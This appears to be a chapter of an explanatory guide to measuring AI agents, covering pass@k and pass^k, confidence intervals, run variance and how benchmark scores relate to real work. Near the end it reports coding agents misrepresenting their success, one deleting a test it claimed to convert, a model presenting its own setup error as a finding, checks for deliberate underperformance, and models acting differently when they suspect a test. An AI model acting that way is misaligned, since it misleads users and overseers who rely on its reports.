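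The simpler calculation, (6/8)^4, gives 0.32, but this method overestimates on average. The observed rate c/n can be above or below the true rate, and an overestimate raises the fourth power by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The counting formulas are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero, but the estimate for a single task can still be wrong. The agent in this example could fail four times in a row, even though its estimated pass@4 is 1.

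### Two agents with the same average

An average success rate of 60 percent can come from an agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks or from one that solves each task in 60 percent of attempts.

| Agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Erratic | 60% | 0.999 | 0.017 |

The erratic agent has a probability of 1 − 0.4^8 (about 0.999) of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and 0.6^8 (about 0.017) of succeeding every time. It is the better choice for a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep one that works. Pass@k suits this use, provided that someone can recognise the successful attempt, for example with good tests, and that the failed ones do no damage. The measure is less suitable when an agent files returns for customers, because it can't simply try again after filing the wrong one.

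Pass^k is the right measure for customer service, because customers with the same request should get the same correct treatment. The plain success rate is enough to estimate how many requests an agent will handle correctly, if the benchmark's tasks resemble those requests.

pass^8 is easy to mistake for the chance that an agent serves eight customers in a row correctly. If each customer brings a different, randomly chosen task, that chance is 0.6^8, or 1.7 percent, for both agents. The steady agent's advantage is that it always fails on the same tasks, so a company could identify them and pass them to people.

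In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in more than 60 percent of τ-bench's retail trials, but that its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was below 25 percent. Pass^8 would have been more than 60 percent if GPT-4o had always succeeded or always failed on each task, and about 2 percent if every task had been equally hard for it. Its results therefore varied both from task to task and between trials of the same task.

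A more recent example comes from Toolathlon Verified, a corrected version of the 108 tool-use tasks in Toolathlon. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic gives these results from three trials per task:

| Model | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 79.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
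| Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 65.7% |

Opus 5 passed 79 tasks every time, failed 14 every time and had mixed results on 15. Opus 4.8 is ahead by one task on pass@3 and behind by two on pass^3, so these results don't establish which model is more consistent. The results also can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's, because the tasks are different and three successes in a row are easier than eight.

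### The error from a small number of tasks

A benchmark with few tasks gives an imprecise score, even if every task is sound. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. If an agent tries N tasks once each and succeeds at a rate of p̂, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / N)

and the 95 percent confidence interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. For 50 tasks and a success rate of 60 percent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The interval is 60 ± 14 points, from 46 to 74 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and a margin of 3 points would take more than 1,000.

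This formula is an approximation for large samples, and it is inaccurate when an agent passes nearly all or nearly none of the tasks. An agent that passed all 20 tasks in a benchmark would get a margin of error of zero, which is clearly wrong.

Repeating trials can reduce the error, but only part of it. Let p_i be the agent's true success rate on task i. With n trials per task, the variance of the measured success rate (the square of its standard error) is

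(V_between + V_within / n) / N

V_between is the variance of p_i from task to task, and V_within is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures how unpredictable the agent is on a given task. More trials reduce only the contribution of V_within. The steady agent has no variation within tasks, and the erratic agent has none between them. The table gives the 95 percent margins for these two agents on 50 tasks. It also includes Miller's example of an agent whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent.

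| Trials per task | Steady | Evenly spread | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±13.6 | ±13.9 | ±13.6 |
| 2 | ±13.6 | ±11.3 | ±9.6 |
| 5 | ±13.6 | ±9.5 | ±6.1 |
| 20 | ±13.6 | ±8.4 | ±3.0 |

An evaluator who counted 20 trials on each of 50 tasks as 1,000 independent results would report a margin of error of 3 percentage points for any agent with a 60 percent success rate. If the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, the correct margin is more than four times as large. Miller recommends averaging the trials for each task, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

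Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, estimated both parts of the variance for ordinary question-and-answer tests. Language models scored about 83 percent on two question sets, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Extra trials would therefore be more useful for the fallacy questions.

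Tasks can also be related to each other, which makes a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The telecom tasks of τ²-bench could have the same problem, since a program composes them from a limited set of faults. An agent that can't repair one of those faults will fail every task that includes it. To correct for this, evaluators add a term for each pair of related tasks:

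SE_clustered² = SE² + (sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) over related pairs) / N²

Here s_i is the agent's score on task i, s̄ is its average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If the agent tends to succeed or fail on related tasks together, the sum is positive and the interval widens.

### Which tasks the interval refers to

The width of a confidence interval depends on whether the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the benchmark or about others like them. In a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller and colleagues call accuracy on the benchmark's own tasks *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on the wider set of similar tasks *generalized accuracy*. The interval for benchmark accuracy reflects only variation between trials, because the tasks are fixed. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval, because a different selection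 of tasks would have given a different score. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench for publishing margins that cover only the variation between runs. The leaderboard gives Opus 5.5 a success rate of 64.8 ± 3.1 percent on version 4.0. For new tasks of the same kind, the margin could be as large as 11.5 points, which is what the simple formula gives for 66 tasks. The 3.1-point margin is appropriate for estimating how the same agent would do on the same 66 tasks again.

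Two results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 illustrate how much a standard error can depend on whether it includes variation between tasks. The standard error is 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, and 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70. Both tests used at least ten trials per task. The smaller figures match what the simple formula gives when all 660 or 990 trials (10 or 15 per task) are treated as independent. The larger ones probably include variation between tasks, so the scores on Terminal-Bench-Science are not necessarily less precise.

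The wider interval also assumes a hypothetical population of tasks, since people write the tasks instead of drawing them at random. For Terminal-Bench, the interval at best applies to other tasks that the same contributors might have written and the same reviewers accepted, with the same preference for hard ones. It doesn't account for faulty graders or for the difference between those tasks and a company's own work.

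### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task. Let d_i be agent A's score on task i minus agent B's. The standard error of the difference is √(Var(d) / N), and

Var(d) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the agents tend to pass the same tasks. This makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

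If agent A passes 60 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 50, treating the two scores as unrelated gives a difference of 10 ± 13.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. But if both agents passed the same 46 tasks, then A alone passed 14 and B alone passed 4. The variance of the per-task difference, Var(d), is then 0.18 − 0.10², or 0.17, and the difference in scores is 10 ± 8.1 points, which is reasonable evidence that A is better at this kind of task.

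Pairing helps only when the agents find the same tasks hard. If their successes were unrelated, A alone would pass about 30 tasks and B alone about 20, and the margin would still be 13.7 points. Pairing also can't remove the luck of individual trials, since A's luck has nothing to do with B's. Repeated trials reduce that part of the error, so the two methods work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

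| Method | Smallest difference that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many trials | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial | 8 points |
| Paired, many trials | 2–4 points |

Wang found that, across many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two agents' scores was about the same as the standard error of one agent's score when both agents attempted the same tasks once. With 50 tasks and success rates around 60 percent, that error is about 7 points, so a published difference needs to be about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

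A paired comparison requires each agent's results on each task, which a leaderboard's list of averages doesn't provide. Separate margins of error for each agent can't replace those results, because the error of a difference depends on the pair of agents compared.

### How much a score changes between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the agent and the tasks stay the same. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 percent, but individual runs ranged from 28.8 to 32.4 percent.

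An agent's runs can differ even when the temperature is set to 0. The model should then always choose the most likely next token, but small rounding differences on the servers can change that choice. In one pair of runs, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens before the wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

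A lower temperature can also change the agent's ability. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. At a lower temperature, an agent might always pass a task it used to pass 70 percent of the time and always fail one it used to pass 30 percent of the time. This turns variation within tasks into variation between tasks, which extra trials can't reduce.

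Given these results, a gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs is weak evidence of a real improvement. The median standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). If the scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time and by at least 3 points about a sixth of the time.

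To plan a comparison, let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the improvement that the evaluator wants to detect. The number of runs needed for each agent is

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

If each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, 9 runs per agent give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent, and detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2.

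Smaller benchmarks need many more runs. With 50 tasks instead of 500 and the same variation within each task, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take almost 90 runs per agent. Even then, the result would apply only to those 50 tasks.

The three models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested are much weaker than the current leaders, whose scores may vary by a larger or smaller amount. The harnesses never shortened the agent's history, though many commercial harnesses do. The behaviour of a simulated user and differences between machines can also add variation.

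Large differences in score are still convincing, but those between neighbouring leaderboard entries often aren't. In a mid-2026 version of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which used five trials per task, only two of the 12 gaps between neighbouring entries were larger than the margin of error for the difference.

### Princeton's measures of reliability

pass^k measures whether an agent succeeds repeatedly under the same conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on the engineering of aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors to develop a broader set of 12 measures. At Princeton University, they tested 15 models on the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench without known faults and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that search the web and work with files.

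| Dimension | What they tested | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, steps and costs over five runs | Outcomes still varied considerably. Agents chose similar actions but in different orders. |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most agents coped with failures and new formats. Rewording caused some of them more trouble. |
| Predictability | How well an agent's stated confidence matched its results | Confidence became more accurate on average. On GAIA, it did not become better at separating successes from failures. |
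| Safety | Broken rules and the severity of the harm, according to a judge model | Recent models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability, which is the average of the first three dimensions. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

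The measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p̂_i − 1)²

where p̂_i is the share of trials that the agent passes on task i. It is 1 if every task has the same result each time, even if that result is always failure. On Princeton HAL's public dashboard, one agent with a success rate of 78.5 percent had a consistency of 0.50, while another with a success rate of 32.1 percent had 0.69. The second agent probably failed the same tasks again and again. A buyer therefore needs to look at consistency and success together.

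The number of trials also affects this measure. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing each task should score 0, but with only five trials per task it would score 0.2 on average, because chance often produces lopsided results such as four passes and one failure. Comparing scores based on different numbers of trials would be misleading.

Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from ability, but their predictability score doesn't fully separate them. It is 1 minus the Brier score:

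1 − average of (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and y_i is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its success rate. On the dashboard, the predictability scores of all 13 agents were within 11 points of their success rates. Some of the improvement in overall reliability may therefore simply reflect better performance on the tasks.

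Rabanser and colleagues score safety as 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations and leave it out of the overall average. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1 percent of trials and no harm in the rest scores 0.99. Averaging that score with those for the other dimensions would make a serious problem almost invisible, so they recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

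The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a judge model assessed the violations. The 26 airline tasks are too few for small differences between agents to be meaningful. The separate measures are more useful than the overall score because users can choose the ones that matter for their work.

### Kinds of task, severity and partial progress

Two agents can have similar average success rates even when they succeed at different kinds of tasks. In the original τ-bench results, Mistral Large passed 30.7 percent of retail trials and 22.4 percent of airline trials, while Mixtral 8x22B passed 17.7 and 31.6 percent. Yao and colleagues gave the two domains equal weight, which puts the models only 2 points apart. The gap grows to 6 points if every task has equal weight, because retail has more than twice as many tasks. Mixtral's better airline result may not reflect more skill,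 since an agent that did nothing could pass 38 percent of those tasks.

Results can also differ within a domain. Yao and colleagues found that retail tasks became harder as they required more changes to the database. An agent could therefore succeed more often than the benchmark average at a shop whose customers mostly make one simple request, and less often at a shop with complicated orders. Reporting results by type of task helps, but each group has fewer tasks, so its margin of error is wider.

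The average also gives a mistaken refund the same weight as a harmless failure. How much this matters depends partly on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

Pass-or-fail grading leaves out partial progress, which can be substantial. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, a judge model checks legal documents against a list of criteria, with a median of 56 per task. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 met 93.7 percent of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 23.6 percent of tasks. Harvey, which created the benchmark, tested the model on a private set of tasks and found that it met 94.1 percent of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 11.7 percent of tasks.

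Which result matters more depends on whether someone reviews the documents before they are used. A lawyer who reviews every document may save time with a draft that meets 94 percent of the criteria, if the missing parts are easy to find. A company that sends documents out without review needs to know how many are completely correct.

Partial credit can also reward work that leaves the user worse off. The τ-bench agent exchanged only one of Yusuf Rossi's two items, which made the second exchange impossible. A grader that gave half a point for this would rank the agent above one that had changed nothing and left both exchanges possible.

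## What a benchmark score predicts about real work

Even a fair and precise score only measures how an agent did on benchmark tasks. Predicting how it will do at real work requires knowing how that work differs from the tasks, and whether each difference makes the score overstate or understate the agent's ability.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

A grader needs a definite right answer, so task writers remove ambiguity before an agent sees the task. The log-rotation instruction names the log, the configuration file and the result that the tests will check. A colleague might only mention that the shop's disk is filling up, and the agent would have to decide what was wrong and what would count as fixed. People still make most decisions of this sort. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, users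 made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. Benchmarks mostly test this second kind of decision and leave out unclear goals, so their scores make agents look better at real work than they are.

Real work also depends on information people remember but never write down. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, looked at why AI hadn't automated ordinary emails. A reply about a project may depend on what two people discussed last week, and a reply about a job depends on whether the recipient wants it. An AI given only the message lacks this information. A benchmark's container or database usually holds everything the agent needs, which is another reason scores overstate how well agents do real work.

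Length doesn't necessarily make a task hard for an agent. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at base difficulty, although a run takes a long stretch of play without help. But a game has fixed rules and an obvious goal. ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, adds changing responsibilities and organisational rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent.

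Testing an agent without colleagues can make its score too low or too high as a prediction of real work. A programmer who finds a bug report unclear can ask the person who wrote it, and a reviewer may catch a mistake before it does harm. An agent with one attempt and no feedback has neither advantage, so its score understates what it could do in a team. But nobody edits the same files while it works, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone that its solution is right.

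Tests also fail to measure much of what makes work good. Xuan and colleagues mapped existing interactive benchmarks and found that most judge the final result and few test whether an agent notices and repairs its own mistakes. A coding agent that passes with a brittle patch gets the same score as one that finds the cause of the fault and leaves the rest of the program intact, which makes agents that write poor code look better than they are.

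Rare errors are also easy to miss. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes software for analysing agents' behaviour. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of the sessions. One said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. If such an error occurs independently in 2 percent of trials, 66 trials have a 26 percent chance of containing none (0.98^66). A 95 percent chance of at least one error requires 149 trials, and the grader could still miss it.

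The success rate can rank agents wrongly when these errors are expensive. Suppose that a correct result saves $50, an ordinary failure wastes $10 and a serious error costs $2,000. If agent A succeeds in 90 percent of trials and makes serious errors in 2 percent, its average value per task is

0.90 × $50 − 0.08 × $10 − 0.02 × $2,000 = $4.20

Agent B succeeds in only 85 percent of trials but makes serious errors in 1 percent, so its average value is $21.10. The success rate has the opposite bias, understating an agent's value, when failures do little harm and successes are easy to recognise. For example, a program can check a formal mathematical proof, so a model that proved one important theorem in a hundred attempts would still be valuable.

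Benchmark builders prefer hard tasks, so scores also understate how well agents do routine work. APEX-Agents tests agents on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote these tasks and used language models to help make them harder. Epoch AI says it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from actual work.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR, a non-profit that doesn't sell AI models, measured how much the tests in SWE-bench Verified miss. It recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's 12 software projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They weren't told which patches came from people. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

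They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so a rejection didn't always mean that a patch was bad. METR corrected for this by dividing:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate for the agent's patches / 0.68

An agent whose patches were good enough 34 percent of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

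The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as one from a person. The maintainers also couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on, and METR told them not to hold missing tests against a patch, which favoured the agents. But each agent got only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage because a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore concludes only that a score of 60 percent shouldn't be read as 60 percent of real bugs resolved, not that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

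METR also had maintainers review 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark was much less favourable to the tests, but it focused on tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are more likely.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. When METR included all five models, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. When it included only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could easily be zero. The gap may also be different for newer models.

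### Coding agents in everyday use

A good patch doesn't necessarily save developers time. In a 2025 field experiment, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, even though the best models at the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. Those models are now far behind the leading ones, so the experiment is poor evidence about current tools, but it shows that a respectable score didn't guarantee faster work.

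Anthropic's study covers far more people but uses a weaker measure of success. A model read each Claude Code session and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. "Verified success" also required evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change to the code or the user's confirmation. Software professionals reached verified success in about 30 percent of sessions, and people in other occupations in about 26 percent. In sessions that produced code, both groups achieved at least partial success almost 90 percent of the time. Many sessions that were at least partly successful but not verified may have gone well without leaving such evidence, so neither measure gives the agent's real success rate. Anthropic also can't see whether people later used the code, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its product works.

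The user's expertise made a large difference. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate expertise. Anthropic compared work of similar kind and value, but the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that was going badly could make the user look less expert.

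More recent evidence points to larger benefits inside AI companies. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also measured improvement on benchmarks, so it can't show whether research with less clearly defined goals sped up as much.

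### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI, which sells Codex, also studies how its own researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, is about work that researchers actually wanted done, not tasks written for a test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

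| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents. This could greatly affect the overall success rate, because success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52 percent. If they switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also give harder work to a better agent because they trust it more, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

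OpenAI described the basic method in a September report and updated the method for the November comparison. A model classified each task as a success or failure, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If open-ended tasks were more often uncertain, excluding them probably inflated the agents' success rate. The September report also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A count of unaided successes leaves out the tasks in which people intervened, so it understates how much work researchers and agents can finish together.

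Anthropic instead estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. As The Rundown AI explains, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The two companies' figures don't show whose agents do more, because Anthropic's is a percentage of all such work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's covers only delegated tasks. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46 percent of that, agents would have finished 23 percent of the total.

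### Work at Epoch AI and freelance projects

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research project design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

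This doesn't mean that the models could do 65 percent of the work, because according to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from.

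Epoch AI had also removed a simple charting task, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The institute now automates part of that work. Leaving out a job that a model can already do makes the model look slightly further from automating Epoch AI's work than it is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met the standard for employees. Because the test has so few tasks, all from one organisation, its results are more reliable for identifying what goes wrong than for measuring the exact gaps between models.

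The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work, with 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with the work of the professional who originally did the job, and an agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety developed the index with Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

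In the first results that Scale AI published, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 percent of the total. The original freelancers had earned $1,720 for those six, which is 1.2 percent of the $143,991 earned for all the projects. Manus's share by value was lower than its success rate because the projects it completed were worth about $290 on average, compared with $600 for all projects. The newest models complete substantially more projects than their predecessors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, so the 2.5 percent figure no longer reflects current ability.

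### Customer service outside the simulator

Companies that use customer-service agents often track a resolution rate, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person. This rate and a τ-bench score can't substitute for each other. Mia Li's request counts as resolved if the agent correctly refuses it and she gives up, or if the agent breaks the rules and cancels her booking. A request about a locked SIM card counts as unresolved when the agent correctly transfers the customer to a person. A company that sells such agents also has a reason to prefer whichever definition of resolution gives the highest rate.

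A fairer comparison could follow METR's design. Staff who know the policy would review a random sample of real conversations and the resulting database changes, without knowing whether an agent or an employee had handled them. They would also need to follow up on customers who left, because some may have called again the next day. Tests in which people play τ-bench customers replace only the simulator, so the shop, policy and requests are still artificial.

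### How well one benchmark predicts another

If scores on very different benchmarks rise and fall together, a score on one of them says something about tasks that neither includes. A simple model of this is

score_ij = a_j + b_j × g_i + e_ij

where g_i is the general ability of model i, a_j and b_j describe benchmark j, and e_ij is everything specific to that model on that benchmark, including luck. If the specific part is unrelated to general ability, the share of the variation in benchmark j that the general factor explains is

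b_j² Var(g) / (b_j² Var(g) + Var(e_j))

The share of variation that the general factor explains depends on which models are compared. Suppose that b_j is 1 and the specific part has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models range from weak to strong and their general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, the general factor explains 94 percent of the variation. Among leading models, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it explains 26 percent. A general factor can therefore account for most of the difference between old and new models but little of the difference between the current best ones.

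The six models tested on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 show a mild form of this. Their two scores have a correlation of 0.94, so one accounts for 89 percent of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). Without Fable 5, which led by a wide margin on version 3.0, the correlation is 0.84 and the share falls to 70 percent. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and two versions of one benchmark should agree more closely than two unrelated benchmarks.

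Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates separate versions for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the general index when it came out, with 166 points to 164 for Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. An index like this is useful for following progress over time, but it assumes that one scale is a reasonable summary, so it can't show on its own how much of the variation a general factor explains.

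A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile on a different benchmark, GDPx. SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells subscriptions to its analyses, built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the model first overall but considered it bad at software engineering. Someone choosing a coding agent should therefore give more weight to several coding benchmarks than to an overall ranking.

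General scores are also a rough guide to work that no benchmark covers. By late October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, yet the two models performed about equally well on Epoch AI's own work. A point on an index or a percentage scale doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. A rise from 60 to 70 percent may change little if someone still has to check every result, while a rise from 95 to 99 percent may let a company stop checking.

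### When a failure is misleading

A genuine success shows that an agent can do the task at least some of the time. A failure is weaker evidence, because the agent may have the ability but not have shown it under the test conditions. Getting a model to show what it can do, called *elicitation*, may require clearer prompts, more time and tokens, better tools, several attempts or advice from an expert. The harness can also make a large difference, as it did for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

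The comparisons with real work have the same limitation, since METR's agents couldn't revise their patches and Epoch AI's models got no feedback on their drafts. Both tests fairly measure work done without help, but a company whose staff review and correct an agent's work could get much better results from the same model. Anthropic found that experienced users succeed about twice as often as novices, which suggests how much good direction may add.

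Poor elicitation is most serious when people treat a low score as evidence of safety. If an agent fails to break into a test network, a developer might decide that the model needs no safeguards against hacking, when an attacker with a better harness could get the same model to break in. Evaluators should first try hard to make the model succeed and report what they tried. They should also read the failed trials, because a model that found the right approach but ran out of tokens is much closer to success than one that never understood the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

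A model could also fail on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it used another AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR concluded in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that strategic underperformance was unlikely, partly because of what the review found. It also asked OpenAI a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers made METR more confident in the results.

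Models now often suspect that they are being tested. A genuine success still shows ability, but good behaviour when a model suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it believes the customer, money and consequences are real.
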